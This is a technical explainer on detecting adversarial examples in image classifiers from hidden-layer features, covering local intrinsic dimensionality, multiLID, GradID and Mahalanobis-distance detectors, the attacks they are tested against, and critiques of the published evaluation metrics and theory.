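# Detecting adversarial examples from hidden-layer features: local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

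## What is a feature-space detector, and how is it tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the standard illustration, in which adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, although a person still sees a panda. An attacker computes this pattern from the network itself, whereas random noise of the same strength rarely changes the network's answer.

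Every attack has a perturbation budget, the largest change it may make to the input, measured in a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance across all pixels, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

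Detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours try to identify adversarial examples from a network's hidden-layer features, so that those inputs can be rejected. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that researchers had turned to detection, which looked easier, because no defence had yet made a classifier label adversarial examples correctly.

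### From features to a decision

A neural network classifier is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and an input's features are the vector of activations it produces in a hidden layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes how, in an image network, early layers usually represent shapes and colours, later layers compose these into parts of objects, and the final representation is the prediction. The last step produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

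A network's output probabilities are not a reliable way to detect adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), found that one network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. Because a network can be highly confident when it is wrong, a detector needs other evidence.

A feature-space detector computes a score from a trained classifier's hidden-layer features for each input, without changing the classifier. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input; otherwise it keeps the classifier's label. The LID detector scores an input by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it, and the Mahalanobis detector by its distance from the nearest class mean. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) uses the number of nearest training examples whose label differs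 from the predicted one. Rejecting an input does not recover its correct label, so a person or another system still has to classify it.

*Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) places feature-space detectors in a wider family that also covers out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, whether or not anyone altered them. A photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution for a network trained on animals and vehicles. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Mahalanobis detector for both tasks. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because an ordinary out-of-distribution input, such as the house number, is not designed to fool the network.

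### The off-manifold hypothesis

All these detectors rest on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie near the region that natural images occupy, but outside it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and most combinations of values look like static. Natural images are thought to occupy a thin, curved region of much lower dimension, called the data manifold.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) make the argument most plainly in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Moving along the manifold can change what an image really shows. An adversarial perturbation leaves that content unchanged, so they reason that it must push the image off the manifold. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) add, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, that an attack can usually alter every coordinate of the input, whereas clean data vary in comparatively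 few directions. An attack that alters every coordinate will very probably leave the manifold, though it may stay close to it.

How easily a detector can exploit this depends on where the altered image ends up. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three cases for an image that the network now assigns to the wrong class:

- It lies far from the clean examples of that class, and a measure of density exposes it.
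- It lies close to them and well away from the decision boundary, in a sort of pocket, where detection is very hard.
- It lies close to them and close to the boundary as well, so that examples of both classes surround it.

They concede that density may fail when the image sits very near the wrong class. For such cases they also measure uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and recording how much the prediction varies.

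Feinman and colleagues use hidden layers because they expect deeper ones to "unwrap" the manifold into something flatter, where simple measures of distance and density work better than they do on pixels. Papernot and McDaniel give a different reason. An altered image of a panda starts out next to the original in pixel space but ends up among examples of another class at the output, so at least one layer must have moved it toward that class. Checking the nearest training examples at every layer should reveal the change.

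Feinman and colleagues followed this movement in a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. After each step of an iterative attack, they estimated the density of training examples around the altered digit in the last hidden layer. Density under the correct class fell and density under the wrong class rose, and the curves usually crossed near the point where the predicted label changed. Feinman and colleagues interpreted this as movement towards the wrong class but not onto its manifold. The result is also slightly worrying for detection, because the features came to look more like those of the wrong class as the attack went on.

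The hypothesis remains an assumption, and Feinman and colleagues call it one. Bulusu and colleagues assert nearly the reverse, that the altered image still belongs to the data manifold because the change is imperceptible. They may disagree partly about how thick the manifold is, and nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural images that could settle the question. Either way, a detector only needs adversarial examples to score differently from clean inputs on the statistic it computes.

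### Combining scores from several layers

A network has many hidden layers, and the most telling one varies. Lee and colleagues found that scores from early layers often separated clean from abnormal inputs better than scores from the final features did. The LID and Mahalanobis detectors therefore use layer-score combination. They compute one score per layer, $s_1(x), \dots, s_L(x)$, and feed the scores to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds them:

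$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell s_\ell(x)\right)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial, if larger scores mean greater suspicion. To learn the weights $\alpha_\ell$ and the constant $b$, researchers attack clean images, compute scores for both versions and fit the regression to tell them apart. An uninformative layer gets a weight near zero. Ma and colleagues also labelled noisy images as clean, with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation, because a useful detector should not flag harmless noise.

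Because of the fitting step, the finished detector has learned from the output of a particular attack. Feinman and colleagues had already objected to another group's detector trained on adversarial examples, on the grounds that the training attacks are a subset of all possible attacks and no one knows how comprehensive that subset is. Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both respond to this objection with transfer tests, training the regression on one simple attack and evaluating it on more complex ones. DkNN counts disagreeing neighbours across the layers and needs no such regression.

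### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both together, so neither figure means much alone. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and found a 40% false alarm rate at a 70% detection rate.

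When attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true detections. If 10 inputs out of 10,000 are adversarial, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about 500 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Many papers instead lead with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no one would use, it can make a detector look better than it is. Lee and colleagues report an example from out-of-distribution detection, in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given house numbers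 as the abnormal inputs. Using the softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of 89.88% but detected only 32.47% of the house numbers at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Papers differ in which class they call positive. Ma and colleagues treat adversarial examples as positive, so their true positive rate is the detection rate. Lee and colleagues treat clean inputs as positive, so their "TNR at TPR 95%", the true negative rate when the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs, is the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided that the direction of the score is also reversed. Lee and colleagues also mix up two of these measures. In their introduction, they report 95.8% as the Mahalanobis detector's true negative rate for one attack on CIFAR-10, but in their results they report the same figure as the AUROC for the same attack and type of network.

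### The attacks that recur

Six attacks recur in tests of these detectors. Most use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss measures how badly the output fits the true label, and the gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method (FGM in Ma and colleagues' paper), moves every pixel once by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$.
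- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result to the budget; BIM-a stops once the label changes, while BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated steps within the budget but begins from a random starting point, and according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) it has become the standard benchmark attack.
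- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, devised to measure how robust a classifier is, looks for a small Euclidean change that alters the label.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes the two most effective pixels at a time until the image gets the wrong label.
- Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which other papers call CW or Opt, searches for a nearby image with the wrong label by minimising distance and a misclassification term together.

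A detector's test results depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the CW attack, Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the smallest possible perturbation. A detector that catches FGSM may therefore be detecting only perturbations that are larger than necessary.

CW deserves a closer look because later attacks on detectors reuse its structure. For a target class $t$ it minimises

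$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The left-hand term keeps the altered image close to the original. The right-hand term falls as the target's logit overtakes its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the attacker finds a suitable value by search. With $\kappa = 0$ the image only just crosses the decision boundary. A large $\kappa$ gives a high-confidence adversarial example, one well past the boundary.

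### Detector-unaware and adaptive attacks

An attack that uses any of these methods against the classifier alone is detector-unaware, which many papers call oblivious. An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The attacker usually extends the objective being minimised so that it is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector does not flag the input. An attacker without access to the detector's parameters can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, since the same input may also fool the original detector.

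In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them with attacks tailored to each. Researchers who proposed detectors in 2018 therefore knew that their detectors would be tested against such adaptive attacks.

One detector, a network with an extra output class for adversarial inputs, flagged 98.5% of MNIST CW examples made without taking the detector into account. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ distance from the original digit rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

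Carlini and Wagner's results for feature density are the most relevant to the later detectors. Feinman and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 85 to 93% for density and dropout uncertainty together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that on CIFAR-10, density failed even against a CW attack that didn't account for the detector, because the adversarial examples often had a higher density score than the clean originals. Density worked on MNIST until Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack. They first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the image until its density exceeded that of half the training examples. This took changes large enough for people to begin to notice, so density still gave some protection on MNIST.

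Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to defeat. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to a quantity that gradient descent could not minimise well, rewrote it, and reached a success rate of 98%. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times larger than without the defence, though people still could not see them. A failed adaptive attack may thus reflect a badly chosen objective rather than a strong detector.

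Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, which casts doubt on the off-manifold hypothesis. Ma and colleagues cited this study and ran their own adaptive attack against LID. Papernot and McDaniel ran adaptive attacks against DkNN.

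## How does local intrinsic dimensionality separate adversarial from clean inputs?

The LID score relies on the fact that the number of neighbours grows faster with distance when the data fill more dimensions. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In $m$ dimensions, volume grows in proportion to $r^m$, so two radii and their volumes are enough to work out the dimension:

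$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

With data, probability takes the place of volume. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the input $x$. The definition that Ma and colleagues use compares $F$ at radius $r$ with $F$ at a slightly larger radius:

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\left(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\right)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

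Here $F'(r)$ is the rate at which $F$ grows at radius $r$. The LID of $x$ is the limit of the formula's value as $r$ shrinks to zero. If the data fill an $m$-dimensional surface evenly around $x$, then $F(r) = c\,r^m$ for some constant $c$, and the formula gives exactly $m$. Real data are uneven, so LID is usually not a whole number.

### Estimating LID from a few neighbours

Nobody knows $F$ for natural images, so a detector has to estimate LID from the distances $r_1(x) \le \dots \le r_k(x)$ between the input and its $k$ nearest neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator picks the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable:

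$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\frac{1}{\bar{\ell}(x)}, \qquad \bar{\ell}(x) = \frac{\ln(r_1/r_k) + \ln(r_2/r_k) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}{k}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(x)$ is the average of $\log(r_i/r_k)$ over the neighbours of $x$, where $r_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$ and $r_k$ is the distance to the farthest one. The estimate is $-1/\bar{\ell}(x)$. When data fill $m$ dimensions evenly, $-\log(r_i/r_k)$ averages about $1/m$, so the estimate is about $m$.

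Suppose that $k = 4$ and the neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0, their mean is −0.289, and the estimate is about 3.5. Now suppose that the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.105, −0.051, −0.020 and 0, their mean is −0.044, and the estimate is about 22.6. (Some versions divide by $k-1$, because the last term is always zero. That would lower both scores by a quarter and leave their order unchanged.)

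An input whose neighbours are all at nearly equal distances gets a high score because points in a high-dimensional region tend to have neighbours spaced this way. In two dimensions, a quarter of the points within a given radius lie within half that radius, but in twenty dimensions only about one in a million do, and almost all the points lie near the outer edge.

The estimator uses only ratios of distances, so the LID score, unlike density, stays the same if every distance is multiplied by ten. Ma and colleagues compare an adversarial point and a normal point that each have 50 neighbours within a fixed radius, a mean distance of 0.19 to those neighbours and a kernel density of 0.92. The LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

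### Ma and colleagues' detector

Ma and colleagues trained a classifier for each of three image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. They discarded the test images that the classifier already got wrong, then used 80% of the rest to fit the detector and 20% to test it. To fit the detector, they

1. took a minibatch of 100 clean images;
2. attacked each image to make an adversarial counterpart, and added random noise of the same size to make a noisy one;
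3. passed all 300 images through the network and recorded their features at every layer;
4. found each image's $k$ nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images, separately at each layer, and computed an LID estimate from the distances;
5. fitted the logistic regression that combines the layers' scores, counting the noisy images as clean.

The neighbourhood size $k$ was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. The detector compares each new input with a minibatch of clean training images. In the published tests, the minibatch for each adversarial image also contained its clean original, which a deployed detector would not have.

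Searching the whole training set for every input would be slow, so the method searches a minibatch instead. This makes the neighbourhood rather wide. A random minibatch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours will usually come from at least two classes, whereas local intrinsic dimensionality is defined in the limit as the neighbourhood's radius shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples but argue that the regression compensates for this. Minibatches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUROC.

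### Results against detector-unaware attacks

Ma and colleagues compared local intrinsic dimensionality with kernel density and dropout uncertainty (which they call Bayesian uncertainty), the two measures that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. For each measure, they trained and tested a logistic regression on the same attack. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Image set | Measure | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW |
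|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density | 78.12 | 98.14 | 98.61 | 68.77 | 95.15 |
| MNIST | Uncertainty | 32.37 | 91.55 | 25.46 | 88.74 | 71.30 |
| MNIST | Both | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density | 64.92 | 68.38 | 98.70 | 85.77 | 91.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty | 70.53 | 81.60 | 97.32 | 87.36 | 91.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
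| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| SVHN | Density | 70.39 | 77.18 | 99.57 | 86.46 | 87.41 |
| SVHN | Uncertainty | 86.78 | 84.07 | 86.93 | 91.33 | 87.13 |
| SVHN | Both | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

LID came first in all fifteen combinations of image set and attack. Ma and colleagues say that it won "by large margins", which is true of FGM on MNIST and SVHN. In four cases, though, its lead over the best rival was less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC against FGM and BIM-a was only about 82%. The comparison gives no detection rates at a low false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform if clean inputs greatly outnumbered adversarial ones.

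In tests of the CW attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, LID scores from the softmax layer gave by far the clearest separation between adversarial and clean images. Scores from the fully connected layers before it only began to separate them, and scores from the convolutional layers did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that fully connected and softmax layers may be more sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

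The result at the softmax layer may have a simpler explanation. For most clean images, the network assigns a probability near 1 to one class and near 0 to the rest. An image just past the decision boundary might get about 0.5 for each of two classes, which puts its output vector about 0.71 away from every confident output in either class. Its nearest neighbours are almost equally distant, so its LID is very high because the network splits its probability between two classes. The CW attack in these tests was the low-confidence version, which leaves images close to the boundary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BIM-b pushes images far past the boundary and the detector still reached an AUROC of 99.78% against it on CIFAR-10.

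### Do the scores transfer to other attacks?

To test transfer, Ma and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detector on FGM and tested it on the other four attacks. The AUROC was 82.30% for BIM-a, 91.61% for BIM-b, 89.93% for JSMA and 93.32% for CW. The last three scores are about six to eight points below those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack. Ma and colleagues concluded that different attacks produce adversarial regions with similar dimensional properties.

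In one of these tests, a dropout-uncertainty detector trained on FGM had an AUROC of 2.65% against BIM-b, so it almost always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. BIM-b's 50 steps end far beyond the decision boundary, where switching off parts of the network hardly changes the prediction. A statistic can thus be unusually high under one attack and unusually low under another, and a regression fitted to the first attack will then score the second attack's images as clean.

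LID can fail in this way too. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023) used larger networks and tested LID detectors on attacks they weren't trained on. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the detector trained on FGSM had an AUROC of 50.0 or 50.1% against each of five other attacks, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, the detector trained on DeepFool had an AUROC of 0.3% against PGD. Replacing the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, raised the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 detector's average AUROC to 77.0%.

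It isn't clear why the two studies disagree so sharply. They used different networks and layers, and Ma and colleagues rescaled the test attack data to fit the training data. If that rescaling used the new attack's own scores, it would have made transfer look easier than it would be for a deployed detector. Either way, the later results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all attacks change local intrinsic dimensionality in the same way.

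None of these attacks took the detector into account. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which nearly always failed. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports adversarial examples that the LID detector classified as benign 97% of the time.

### Why might adversarial examples have high LID?

Ma and colleagues start from the off-manifold hypothesis. If a clean image lies on a low-dimensional manifold, its LID should equal that manifold's dimension, whereas an altered image that has left the manifold probably lies in a region of far higher dimension. Their second argument concerns the neighbours used to estimate LID. Some of the altered image's neighbours should come from the original manifold, because the image is still close to it. If most of them did, the image would probably not be adversarial, so the rest should come from other manifolds.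 Together, these neighbours should span more dimensions than any single manifold does.

This argument is heuristic, and it is hedged with "probably" and "should". It also switches between the dimension of the adversarial region, which describes the altered images that would fool the network, and the detector's measurement, which uses only distances to clean images.

A simple model shows when leaving the manifold would raise the score. Suppose that clean data fill an $m$-dimensional plane evenly and that the altered image sits at height $h$ above it. A ball of radius $r$ around the image meets the plane in a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{r^2 - h^2}$, so for $r > h$

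$$F(r) \propto (r^2 - h^2)^{m/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{LID}_F(r) = m\,\frac{r^2}{r^2 - h^2}$$

This is always greater than $m$, but sometimes only slightly. LID rises by about 1% when $h$ is a tenth of $r$, and more than fivefold when $h$ is nine tenths of $r$. Leaving the manifold therefore raises LID substantially only if the gap is comparable to the distance to the neighbours. A small change in pixels might still produce such a gap in a deep layer, which is one reason to measure LID there.

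#### What Amsaleg and colleagues proved

The theorem often cited in support of LID detection is about the clean input. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) studies a classifier that gives each input the label of its single nearest neighbour. An attacker can fool it by moving the input $x$ in a straight line towards a point $z$ of another class until $z$ becomes the nearest neighbour.

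Let $z$ be the point that one would expect to be the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $x$, and let $\delta$ be the fraction of the distance to $z$ that the attacker covers. Amsaleg and colleagues proved that, in expectation, $z$ becomes the nearest neighbour if

$$\delta \ge 1 - (2k)^{-2/\mathrm{LID}(x)} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, provided that the sample is large enough, $\delta$ is below one half and LID varies continuously around $x$. With $k = 100$, the threshold is about 19% of the distance when the LID is 50, and about 2% when it is 500. Inputs in high-dimensional regions are thus easier to attack.

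Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on features that deep networks extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. As predicted, the necessary move shrank as the input's estimated LID grew, though less steeply than the theorem predicts for very large samples. They only conjecture that the result extends to deep networks used as classifiers. In *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues also examined moves away from the target.

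A theorem about which clean images are easy to attack doesn't imply that attacking an input raises its LID. It could even mean that detection is harder, since the most vulnerable clean images would already have high LID scores.

#### What Weerasinghe and colleagues added

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to fill this gap. They consider a clean point $a$, its perturbed version $b$ and another clean point $c$. Write $s$ for the size of the perturbation, which is the distance from $a$ to $b$, and $y$ for the distance from $b$ to $c$. If $F_b$ describes the distances from $b$ to other data, and $s$ is less than $y$, their theorem gives

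$$\frac{\ln\left(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\right)}{\ln(y/s + \eta)} \;\le\; \mathrm{LID}(b) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\left(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\right)}{\ln(y/s - \eta)}$$

for a small positive $\eta$ and a large enough sample. As the perturbation grows relative to $y$, the denominators shrink, which pushes both bounds up. Weerasinghe and colleagues take this as a theoretical justification for LID detectors.

The theorem supports less than that. A larger perturbation also raises $F_b(s)$, which shrinks the numerators. If the data fill $m$ dimensions evenly around $b$, the two effects cancel and, apart from the small $\eta$, both bounds equal $m$ whatever the size of the perturbation. The theorem also requires $F_b$ to be positive at arbitrarily small distances, so there must be some chance of finding data as close to $b$ as one likes. A point strictly off the manifold of clean data doesn't meet that condition.

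The evidence that LID rises with perturbation size therefore comes from experiments by Weerasinghe and colleagues. They moved 50 randomly chosen images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction of a gradient attack, and both the bounds and the estimated LID rose as the images moved further. Only 5.56% of the moves on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 led towards the reference image rather than away from it. But the perturbations ranged up to 2.5 times the distance between the original and the reference image, and most attacks move an image much less than the distance between two images. For very small perturbations, the bounds became numerically unstable.

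In Ma and colleagues' results, a perturbation's size in pixel space is a poor guide to how easily it is detected. On CIFAR-10 the average $L_2$ perturbation was 2.74 for FGM and only 0.37 for CW, yet the detector's AUROC was 82.38% for FGM and 98.94% for CW. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features. But the explanation has to involve what the network does to the perturbation, which neither theory models.

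### multiLID keeps the individual distance ratios

Lorenz and colleagues accept that LID tends to be higher for adversarial examples but argue that averaging discards useful information. The variance of an estimate from $k$ neighbours is roughly $\mathrm{LID}^2/k$, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 for 20 neighbours and a true LID of 20. Because the variance grows with LID, the estimate is least reliable for clean images with high LID, which a detector is most likely to confuse with adversarial images.

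Averaging also gives the same score to quite different neighbourhoods. The distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 from the first worked case give an LID of about 3.5. So do the distances 0.315, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, where one neighbour is close and the other three are equally far away. Lorenz and colleagues' method, multiLID, avoids the problem by keeping each term separate:

$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)[i] = -\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

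The first neighbourhood now gives the vector (0.69, 0.36, 0.11, 0) and the second gives (1.16, 0, 0, 0). With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, each image has 260 values instead of 13. Lorenz and colleagues feed these to a random forest, which can learn combinations that a logistic regression cannot. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses the same kind of vector to recognise computer-generated images.

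The reported AUROC was much higher for multiLID than for LID. On CIFAR-100, plain LID on a wide residual network had an AUROC of 60.7% against DeepFool and 56.3% against CW. On ImageNet the figures were 60.3% and 62.0%. With multiLID and a random forest, the AUROC was 100.0% for all six attacks on all five combinations of image set and network. With multiLID and logistic regression, it was still at least 99.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from keeping the ratios separate.

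The choice of layers also mattered for plain LID. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against CW rose from 81.20% to 98.81% when it used the last activation layer in every residual block instead of the outputs of three larger blocks.

Perfect scores on a balanced test set of 400 images may overstate how well the detector works. Lorenz and colleagues fitted a separate detector to each attack, with fixed attack settings, and tested it on images from the same attack. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and they say the detector still needs testing against attempts to disguise the attack. The detectors transferred well between some attacks, such as PGD and BIM, but failed to transfer between FGSM and CW on ImageNet.

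### GradID measures the dimension of gradients

The more recent *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) is based on the idea that adversarial examples should have *lower* dimension than clean ones. It uses gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which show how training would adjust the weights in response to an input. Earlier work had suggested that adversarial examples sit in sharp, narrow valleys of the loss and clean images in wide, flat ones. Razmjoo and colleagues reason that a sharp valley forces the gradients to point in a few related directions, which lowers the intrinsic dimension of a set of them. This doesn't contradict the LID results, which come from features rather than gradients.

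To test a single input, Razmjoo and colleagues first collect the gradients of some clean images, 50 in their SVHN experiment, and estimate the dimension of the set. They then add the new input's gradient and estimate the dimension again. If the result falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images, the detector flags the input. On CIFAR-10, it detected 96.4% of adversarial inputs made with FGSM, 100% with PGD, 98.4% with BIM, 92.7% with DeepFool and 100% with CW. On COCO, a set of more complex photographs, detection rates ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%.

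These rates are much less impressive than they look, because thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles should flag about 20% of clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting results at a false alarm rate of 1%.

A more basic problem is that Razmjoo and colleagues compute the gradients using the true label of each input. That label isn't available in deployment, and if it were, a detector could just compare it with the classifier's prediction. For the last layer, the gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, multiplied by the features. It is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong, so the detector may be responding to the classification error itself. In deployment, the predicted label would have to replace the true one, and the published detection rates don't cover that case. Razmjoo and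 colleagues also leave robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

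## How does the Mahalanobis detector measure distance from clean data?

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of a class, scaling each direction by how much clean data vary along it. Unlike LID, which depends on a few nearby examples, it summarises the whole training set in one mean per class and one covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together.

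Suppose that clean features have two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), and vary independently with a variance of 4 along the first and 0.04 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $(u, v)$ from the mean is

$$\frac{u^2}{4} + \frac{v^2}{0.04}$$

Clean data have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 = 1. The point (0, 1) is half as far away in Euclidean terms, but it is five standard deviations from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.04 = 25.

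### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues assume that the features $f(x)$ of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud. Each class has its own centre, but all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. The centres and the shared covariance come from the training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \left(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\right)\left(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top$$

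Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The detector computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d_c(x) = \left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right), \qquad s(x) = \min_c d_c(x)$$

A large $s(x)$ suggests that $x$ may be adversarial. Lee and colleagues use the score $M(x) = -s(x)$, which is high for clean inputs. Under the Gaussian model, the log density of $f(x)$ in class $c$ is $-\tfrac12 d_c(x)$ plus a constant, which is the same for every class because the classes share a covariance. The features are therefore most probable under the nearest class, and $s(x)$ measures how improbable they are under that class.

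Sharing the covariance also helps when each class has few training images. The final hidden layer of the ResNet in these tests has 512 features, but CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix fitted to 500 images would have zero variance in some directions of the 512-dimensional feature space, so it would have no inverse. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids this problem.

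### Why the model yields a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by its link to the softmax function. Let $\beta_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class for features $f$:

$$P(c \mid f) = \frac{\beta_c \exp\left(-\tfrac12 d_c\right)}{\sum_{c'} \beta_{c'} \exp\left(-\tfrac12 d_{c'}\right)}$$

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

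$$d_c = f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is

$$P(c \mid f) = \frac{\exp\left(w_c^\top f + b_c\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(w_{c'}^\top f + b_{c'}\right)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$$

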